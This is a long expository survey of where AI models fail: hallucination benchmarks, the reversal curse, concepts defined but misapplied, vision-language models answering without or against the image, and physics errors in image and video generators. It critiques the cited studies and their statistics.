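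On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. So even the most accurate model usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate after Google's models, 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

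Net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rise to 67 probably understates the improvement, since the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Developers' reports show the same trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently despite some internal sign of uncertainty. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain these answers, because they did not express that uncertainty.

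Everyday questions produce fewer errors than tests designed to be hard. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. Because these conversations are unusually difficult, OpenAI warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use.

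Improvement is less clear where a plausible name is easy to make up. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent software packages when they write code. The share of packages they named that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a similar 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. The five models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

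The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that do not exist. They hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept exists, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The second question implies that the concept exists, and models often accept this even when they would have rejected the concept if asked directly. This is better evidence that models rely on surface cues than a wrong birthday is.

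### The reversal curse

The birthday argument is about information missing from the training text, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models can also fail to use information the text contains. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question followed the order it had learned, giving the description and asking for the name, and 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

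When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples that stated other facts in both orders didn't help.

In another test, on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals.

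The training objective helps to explain the curse. A sentence in which $A$ comes before $B$ trains the model to raise $p(B\mid A)$, the probability of $B$ after $A$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)},$$

so a learner that kept its probabilities consistent would normally raise $p(A\mid B)$ as well. The network has no built-in step that does this. It can still reverse a fact when the fact is in the prompt, so the failure is in how it stores and retrieves facts from training, and not in whether it can work out that "A is B" implies "B is A".

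Later research mostly supports this reading. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They noted that even training on the whole internet would not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models could learn what an inverse relation means, and that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a fix that changes only the training data and keeps left-to-right prediction.

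Training a model to answer reversed questions may not give it a single, reversible version of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with training in which the model fills in hidden words. The models learned new facts about invented celebrities. With ordinary training, accuracy on reversed questions was almost 0%. Filling in hidden words raised it to 86.4% for BERT, an older type of model that reads in both directions, and to 45.0% for the left-to-right model Gemma 3. Accuracy fell back to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

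They then compared the networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not identify the step between them as a reversal. It looks as if the models had stored two separate entries. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the test could have missed a more complicated link. Still, the result is evidence for part of the mechanism claim, because it suggests that models can store facts as one-way associations even if they have learned in general how to reverse a statement.

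### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested the mechanism claim more directly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. They call such failures "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

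The argument is that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the same exam without being able to use the concepts it tests.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to classify examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, it got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The models misclassified about 27.5% of examples, where random guessing would misclassify 50%. The researchers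 report this classification rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean random guessing.

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so the claim that no human would fail in this way needs testing. The post also criticises the doubling, but it wrongly halves the generation and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. Even so, its author doubts that people who can define these concepts would fail as often as the models did.

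The results are good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. Definitions are common in training text, and a model can learn to reproduce them without learning to apply the concept. The results don't show that the models had no grasp of the concepts, since they classified most examples correctly. Some of the literary failures may also have a narrower cause, because rhyme and metre depend on sound, which a model that reads tokens has to infer from text.

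Mancoridis and colleagues also tested the models' consistency. They had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output fitted the concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases, but those of the reasoning model o3-mini were inconsistent in only 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1 was also more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Yet R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks and V3 only 36%. The comparison shows that a model can apply a concept consistently and still apply it wrongly, though these models are now old and their error rates may not apply to current ones.

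## Do vision-language models use the picture they are given?

A vision-language model that correctly says the dog in a photograph has four legs may have counted them, or it may have recognised a dog and given the usual number. Researchers cannot tell which from ordinary photographs, because both methods give the same answer. They have therefore removed the picture, altered it so that the usual answer is wrong, and checked whether models do worse on pictures of things that rarely appear together in the training data.

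### Questions without their pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without sending the images. The right response is that there is no image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested instead confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call these answers mirages. When they added instructions like those benchmarks often use, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

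The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on medical images they had not provided, repeating each request 200 times. Diseases came up more often than normal findings, and the common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user whose photo failed to upload could therefore get a cancer diagnosis without any warning that the model had received no image. Questions about invented concepts mislead language models in a similar way.

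Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images, and defined the mirage score as

$$M=\frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

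The researchers trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the wording of the questions and answer options. The radiologists had not trained on questions from the same source, so they had no chance to learn these patterns. As with the stars and moons, new test questions could not reveal the shortcut because it worked on them too.

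This is strong evidence that the benchmark is weak, but much weaker evidence that models ignore X-rays when they have them. A model that can guess most answers without the images might still use them when they are provided. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

### How much of the mirage score is luck?

The mirage score also gives credit for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, has only yes/no questions, so random guessing gets half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though everything it knew came from the images. One can correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $c$, from both numbers:

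$$M'=\frac{A_{\text{without}}-c}{A_{\text{with}}-c}.$$

On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, which is accuracy without images as a share of accuracy with them, is 71%, or 57% after correcting for chance. Lucky guesses explain part of the score, but much of the model's accuracy still comes from the text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without the images and 68.8% with them, and the correction lowers its mirage score from 47% to 25%. The images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. This contradicts the statement in *Mirage* that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark.

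Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs every model without the images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the rest. With three models and three benchmarks, only 23% to 26% of the questions survived. Luck matters here too. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right on

$$1-0.8^3=0.488$$

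of the questions. B-Clean could therefore discard nearly half of a benchmark in which every question required its image, although the share would be lower if the models tended to make the same guesses.

The cleaned benchmarks also provide some of the best evidence in *Mirage* that models do use images. Every model had failed every remaining question without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%, too high to be explained by random variation between runs. On the cleaned MicroVQA, however, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%, which is below chance. The text still seemed to draw it towards the same wrong answers when it had the microscope images.

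### Two kinds of mirage?

Models answer differently when an image is missing than when they are told it is missing and asked to guess. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in 5. They think that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues it does not use when openly guessing. The comparison cannot rule out that the instruction also made the model more cautious in general.

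*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes Mirage Probes, small classifiers that try to detect from a network's internal activity whether an answer is a mirage. Linear probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, and probes that compared pairs of activations were right 71% to 98%. The proposed explanation is that mirages come from two separate behaviours. Sometimes the model answers from the wording alone, and sometimes it answers from internal visual content it has formed for an image that isn't there. If so, better-worded questions would prevent only the first kind.

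This is still a hypothesis. The results come from two models, and the wording alone may have revealed a good deal in some of the tests, since a simple text classifier reached up to 82%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tries to remove both kinds of mirage by changing the training objective. The remaining mirages were concentrated in cases where a valid image was hard to tell from a wrong one.

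### Pictures that contradict expectations

Removing the image shows what a model can do with text alone. To see what it does when the text and the image point to different answers, researchers use counterfactual images, which they alter to contradict what is usually true.

The four-stripe Adidas logo comes from VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 images by Vo and colleagues. Other images show five-legged pumas, flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a piece missing. The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on a sample of the unaltered subjects. On VLMBias, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were wrong ones that would have been right for the unaltered subject.

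The average covers seven quite different tasks. On one, yes/no questions about optical illusions, the models scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. Their average accuracy on the other six was 11.4%, and on counting animals' legs it was 2.12%. A model can also pick up a misleading expectation from the image itself, not just from knowledge about famous objects. For one task, Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of shapes followed a regular pattern except in one cell. More than half of the models' wrong counts for that cell were the number that would have fit the pattern.

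Parts of VLMBias are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. It is easy to miscount the pieces on a chessboard, so a better test would use counts that anyone can get right.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built such a test from 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is normal, and the other differs in one clearly visible feature, usually one with a small count, such as a rabbit with four ears. They showed each image to 25 people for a few seconds and took the majority answer, which was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. A single person would probably do slightly worse. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on four-option questions about the normal images and 49.5% on those about the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual count 77% of the time.

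A high score on normal images did not predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored highest on altered images, with 64.6%. The models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed and 22% to 36% of images with parts added.

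These models are newer than those in VLMBias and score much higher, but the tests are too different for the scores to measure progress. The two closed models in CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also not their developers' strongest models.

The problem extends beyond counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, which includes images of objects with missing parts, altered fashion logos, unusual colours, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. On the altered images, about half of each model's answers gave what is usually true instead of what the image showed. The prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so these figures probably overstate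 how often models make this error in ordinary use.

Unlike mirages, these errors show that a model's priors can override visible evidence. The correct answer is in the picture and people can find it in seconds, but the model gives the answer that would normally be right. One would expect this failure from training on captions, as in the yellow banana example.

### Is the extra leg lost or ignored?

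A model might miss an extra leg because its image encoder doesn't capture it, or because the language model doesn't use the encoder's output. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoders' output for the leg-counting images, and it was right 95.26% of the time. So the encoders had captured the information needed, at least for this task.

An object's background seems to encourage models to give the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds in VLMBias, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual but wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, possibly because the shape of a leg or a feather can still reveal the animal. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost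 no difference, so recognising the animal in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer.

Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention weights. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the token that produces the answer gave the relevant parts of the image 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. But artificially increasing this attention improved accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings for each. Too little attention may contribute to the errors, but this result is not evidence that it explains most of them.

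Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, found nearly the opposite problem, in which the picture overrides a model's correct general knowledge. They recoloured objects and changed their relative sizes, then tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. When shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour "this" strawberry was, the models usually answered correctly. All three scored over 80% on such questions, for both colour and size. When shown the same picture and asked what colour "most" strawberries are, the models often answered blue. Accuracy on these questions was between 23% and 47%, compared with at least 84% when the picture was normal.

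To follow this conflict inside the network, the researchers used early decoding, which converts the internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. When LLaVA-Next was shown the blue strawberry and asked about the colour of most strawberries, red became more likely in the middle and later layers, but blue overtook it near the end. In over half of such cases, the more likely answer switched at least once. By adding a fixed vector to the internal states, the researchers also changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual one to the pictured one.

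*Pixels Versus Priors* rules out the strongest version of the critics' view, that the picture makes no difference once the model has recognised the object. The type of question may explain much of the disagreement with VLMBias. A blue strawberry on a white background is blue all over, so nearly every patch of it shows the answer. A fifth leg covers only a few patches, and the model has to separate it from the other four and count them all. Models may rely on the picture when the relevant evidence is prominent and fall back on the usual answer when it is harder to extract. The improvement from removing backgrounds fits this explanation, but none of these experiments tested it directly by varying only how prominent the evidence was.

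### Objects in unusual company

A model can also have expectations about which things appear together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how these expectations affect recognition. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions, and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words:

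$$\operatorname{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the fraction of captions that contain word $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the fraction that contain both words. Suppose "broom" appears in 1% of captions and "kitchen" in 2%. If the words were independent, they would appear together in 0.02% of captions. If they appear together in 0.2%, ten times as often, their PMI is $\ln 10=2.3$. If they appear together in only 0.002%, their PMI is $-2.3$. Independent words have a PMI of zero. Some pairs are rare only because one of the words is rare, and dividing by $p(a)\,p(b)$ corrects for that.

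Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images of pairs of objects with high and low PMI and tested whether CLIP, which matches images with captions, could identify one of the objects. They also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs, and tested LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, on two existing benchmarks. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the 5% of cases with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

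| Test | Correlation of accuracy with PMI | Accuracy gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP, generated images | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA (text in images) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 (open-ended questions) | 0.62 | 15 points |

The correlation of 0.97 must describe average accuracy across many images with similar PMI, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It therefore doesn't show that co-occurrence almost determines whether CLIP recognises an object in a particular image. The 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect.

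The pasting experiment is the best evidence that unusual combinations of objects cause errors. Researchers pasted objects of their choice into real photographs, and CLIP did worse when the added object rarely appeared with the main object in captions. Tests with generated images are less conclusive because image generators may draw strange combinations badly, and benchmark questions about rare combinations may be harder for other reasons.

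Training CLIP on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on new such photographs from 10 points to 1, but made little difference on the generated images. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects, but not unusual combinations in general. Using larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap on generated images only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

The results partly support the claim that these models rely on statistical associations. CLIP still recognised many objects in unusual combinations, and both CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are old by 2026 standards. Captions are also an imperfect record of what a picture shows, because people often leave out ordinary things in the background.

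### Examples, hints and tools

A few examples in the prompt might fix the problem if a model can count legs but a prior gets in the way, and should help much less if it cannot count them at all. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested this with questions about number, colour, shape, direction and position. Sixteen worked examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images but by only 2.9 on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. Five model families improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points on normal and altered images combined.

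The examples may instead have helped because they included altered images, which would have taught the models to expect strange animals. Consistent with this, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 32.6 points on counting the legs of altered animals but lost 7.0 on normal ones. A second experiment, which used no examples, makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. Wang and colleagues hid the image tokens whose internal representations most clearly identified the animal. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the counting questions rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, while hiding the same number of random tokens helped less. The model apparently counted better when it had less information about which animal was in the image.

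Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, and that some models questioned whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different sets of examples, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Wang and colleagues also found that their examples helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers. The examples gave no consistent improvement in counting 8 to 16 simple shapes, which models do unreliably even though no prior about animals can interfere.

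Simpler remedies have had modest effects. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what was there, which raised average accuracy on the altered images from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 percentage points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more reasoning up to a point, then fell.

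Cropping or enlarging an image helps some models much more than others. Sun and colleagues gave models crops and enlarged views of exactly the right part of each altered image. A crop raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and an enlarged view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. Of six open-weight models, only one improved with the better of the two views, by half a point. Zooming also cannot correct a model's prior if the model decides when to zoom and is confident enough to answer without doing so. In VLMBias, o4-mini used its image tools on fewer than 30% of the questions, and having them raised its accuracy by only about two points.

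### What the newest models get wrong

The strongest models of late 2026 clearly depend on pictures in at least one difficult test. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about what a photograph or video implies but does not directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the photographs and videos it scored 6.6%, which gives it a mirage score of 12%.

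Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 5 got 30.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra does better but still gets nearly half the questions wrong, and this cannot be because it ignores the pictures altogether.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models according to cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misjudging sizes or which way something faces, and 41% to errors in inferring what the picture does not show. Only 5% were failures to draw the right conclusion from facts the model had already established. The share for perception is surprisingly high, given that the reviewers had rejected questions that tested only perception. It might even be too low, because the researchers counted the most common single error, missing a decisive visual cue (21%), as a failure of inference.

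When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models made the same kind of error. This suggests a shared weakness in how developers build or train them. The errors don't necessarily come from priors, because the error categories describe what was wrong with an answer, not what caused it. For example, a model could misjudge the space between two cars without having a strong expectation about whether a third car will fit.

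Tools helped more here than they did on the altered images. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the questions as agents that could inspect the images repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, the best result. Across the four models, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases where a model mistook an overlap in the picture for a real alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging part of a flat image shows more detail but does not reveal how far away anything is.

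## What goes wrong when models generate images and video?

A model's priors can override what a picture shows when the model interprets it. When the model generates a picture from a text prompt, only the prompt can counteract those priors. Generators prompted for something unusual, such as a horse riding an astronaut, have often drawn the more usual scene of an astronaut riding a horse.

### How a prompt steers generation

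Most image generators use diffusion, which turns noise into an image in small steps, each guided by the prompt. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) describes Google's Imagen. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, a diffusion model uses them to produce an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

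Many generators strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique called guidance. At each step the model predicts the direction from noise to image twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,[\,v(z_t,t,c)-v(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,].$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ pushes the image further in the direction of the prompt. But guidance can only amplify differences the model already makes between prompts, so if the model predicts the same direction for "a horse riding an astronaut" as for "an astronaut riding a horse", no value of $w$ will separate them.

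The text encoder may be part of the cause. Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes its encoder from a version of CLIP, whose contrastive training does little to make it encode who is doing what to whom. The early denoising steps probably matter too, because the model's prediction from nearly pure noise is close to an average of the images that might fit the prompt. If nearly all of them have the astronaut on top, that layout dominates, and later steps mostly fill in the details.

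Image generators also have well-known difficulty drawing a wine glass full to the brim, which may have a different cause. People rarely fill wine glasses more than halfway, but they may still caption a photograph of a half-full one "a full glass of wine". A model trained on such captions learns to associate "full" with a normal serving. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) documents failures of commercial generators on prompts about the state of objects and recommends rewriting the captions in the training data.

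### Does training frequency predict the failures?

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data are public. They searched about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". They generated an image for each of about 769 combinations, and five people rated from 0 to 1 how well each image matched its prompt.

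Among combinations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, the rating rose by 0.31 for every tenfold increase in frequency. With rare combinations, the model often left out the subject or the object. When it failed on common ones, it usually drew both but got the action wrong.

Lovering and Pavlick found only partial support for the idea that models struggle to draw a horse riding an astronaut because they have seen too many pictures of astronauts riding horses. When the requested combination was more common than its reverse, a more frequent reverse lowered the rating. But when the captions never contained the requested combination, images rarely matched the prompt, and the frequency of the reverse made no significant difference. How often the requested subject appeared as the object of other sentences mattered more. A ball chasing a dog is hard to generate because balls are usually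 the thing being chased, and a horse riding an astronaut is presumably hard because horses are usually ridden.

This is fairly good evidence that the model relied on the usual roles of words, though not completely, because it correctly drew some combinations that had appeared ten times or fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also an old model, and Lovering and Pavlick generated only one image per prompt.

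The later Stable Diffusion 3.0 had similar trouble. In *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), the model left the jar open when asked to draw a candle in a sealed jar, and it drew packages next to a pigeon instead of tied to its back. Steering generation with an intermediate representation of the prompt corrected both pictures, so the model was able to draw these scenes, much as the image encoders in the leg-counting test had captured the extra leg.

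### Which failures do reading and generating share?

Suppose the prompt is "three red cubes next to a blue sphere on a table". A generator can draw four cubes, make the sphere red, or put the sphere on top of the cubes. These are errors of count, attribute and spatial relation, and *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) has a category for each. A picture can also match every word of the prompt and still be physically impossible, for example if a cube is sunk halfway into the table.

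In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared models that read images with models that generate them. They started from an existing benchmark of 150 image pairs. CLIP encodes the two images in each pair almost identically, although they differ in some obvious way, such as which direction a dog is facing. Eleven vision-language models answered questions about the differences. Three generators received prompts for the same features, such as a dog in grass looking to the right, and people checked the generated images. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each model got both images right.

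| Concept | Pairs | Reading, 11 models | Generating, 3 models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position and relations | 16 | 52 | 50 |
| Count | 12 | 56 | 47 |
| Orientation | 15 | 57 | 51 |
| Viewpoint | 9 | 58 | 78 |
| State | 27 | 63 | 57 |
| Lettering | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Physical structure | 15 | 69 | 73 |
| Colour and appearance | 14 | 75 | 81 |
| Presence of a feature | 35 | 80 | 57 |

Both kinds of model did badly on position, count, orientation and state. Lettering was much harder to generate than to read, but there were only seven lettering pairs, so a single pair changes a model's score by 14 points.

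The averages don't show how much the generators differed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 35% of pairs right overall, DALL-E 3 59% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 83%. The Gemini model scored below 70%, Basappa and colleagues' threshold for a failure, only on count and lettering. Counting was therefore the only one of the four shared weaknesses that also affected the best generator.

Both kinds of model learn from captions, which seldom mention which way a dog is facing or exactly how many chairs are in a room. This may explain the overlap, though the overlap doesn't prove a common cause. Captions also seldom mention what is absent, which may be why all three generators had trouble with "no" and "without". None of them managed to draw a computer keyboard with the Z key hidden.

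### Using a book as a hammer

A model's grasp of physics is easier to test with actions than with still objects. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with one usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that would not. For driving in a nail, the usual tool is a hammer, but a heavy book can also work. For cutting a carrot, a sponge would not work. If a model has learned what makes a tool work, it should do nearly as well with the book as with the hammer.

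Human raters used a checklist to judge each image or video, including whether the tool was used sensibly and had the right effect. Google's image generator Nano-Banana-2 satisfied 78% of the items with the usual tools, 55% with the unusual ones and 51% with the unsuitable ones. The score for OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 fell by the same amount, from 72% to 49% and 45%, and the score for Google's Veo 3.1 fell further, from 80% to 47% and 42%. With unsuitable tools, the image models' most common failure was to show the tool working anyway, with the sponge slicing the carrot as if the sponge were rigid.

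These prompts left the model to work out what would happen. Li, Hong and colleagues also wrote prompts that described the outcome. With the unusual tools, this raised Nano-Banana-2's score from 55% to 60%, but the scores of the video models, Veo and Sora, fell slightly, so failing to predict the outcome was not the video models' main problem.

Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that the models have mostly memorised familiar interactions. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often each interaction appears in the training data. Some of the failures also have little to do with physics, because the model draws the wrong tool in the first place. Nano-Banana-2's score for including the right objects, with the right properties and in a sensible arrangement, fell from 81% to 60% when the tool was unusual.

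### Does a video model learn the law or copy the nearest example?

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this uncertainty about training data by creating all the data themselves. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes of simple two-dimensional shapes. In the easiest task, the model receives three frames of a ball moving at a constant speed and generates the rest.

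A model trained on 3 million videos of moving balls had an average velocity error of 0.012 for balls within the range of sizes and speeds used in training. Measuring the speed in a perfectly correct video gave an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect within that range. Its error was 0.427 outside the range. Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the range but did not consistently reduce it outside.

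The model only had to keep the ball's speed constant. This test closely resembles Marcus's 1998 experiment, in which small networks failed to repeat numbers unlike those in training.

In further tests, a model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the training videos also included mirror images, in which the balls moved the other way, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares, and red squares into balls, right after the frames it was given, in all 1,400 test cases. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, because the model imitates the most similar training example. Colour mattered most for similarity, followed by size, speed and shape.

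The models were much better at filling gaps in their training data. If training left out a narrow range of speeds, they usually handled the missing speeds correctly. They could also combine familiar things in new ways. In a harder task, each scene had four of eight types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Human judges found that 67% of the videos of new combinations looked physically wrong after training on six combinations, compared with 10% after training on 60.

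The largest of these models had 456 million parameters, and all of them were trained on artificial data, so a large generator trained on real video may not fail in the same way. But the experiment is strong evidence that a model can produce nearly perfect video without learning even a very simple law.

### How good is the physics of current video generators?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested ten newer models on whether their videos follow the gravity, friction and speed given in the prompt. Each model received the first frame of a simulated scene, such as a book sliding into a can, along with a description. The researchers tracked the objects in the generated video, reran the simulation with many different values of gravity, and chose the value that best matched the motion:

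$$\hat g=\arg\min_g L(g),\qquad \text{error}=\left|\frac{\hat g}{g}-1\right|.$$

Here $L(g)$ is the mismatch between the generated motion and the simulation. One prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², but the objects in MiniMax-H3's video fell at 11.8 m/s², an error of 628%. That is a little faster than objects fall on Earth.

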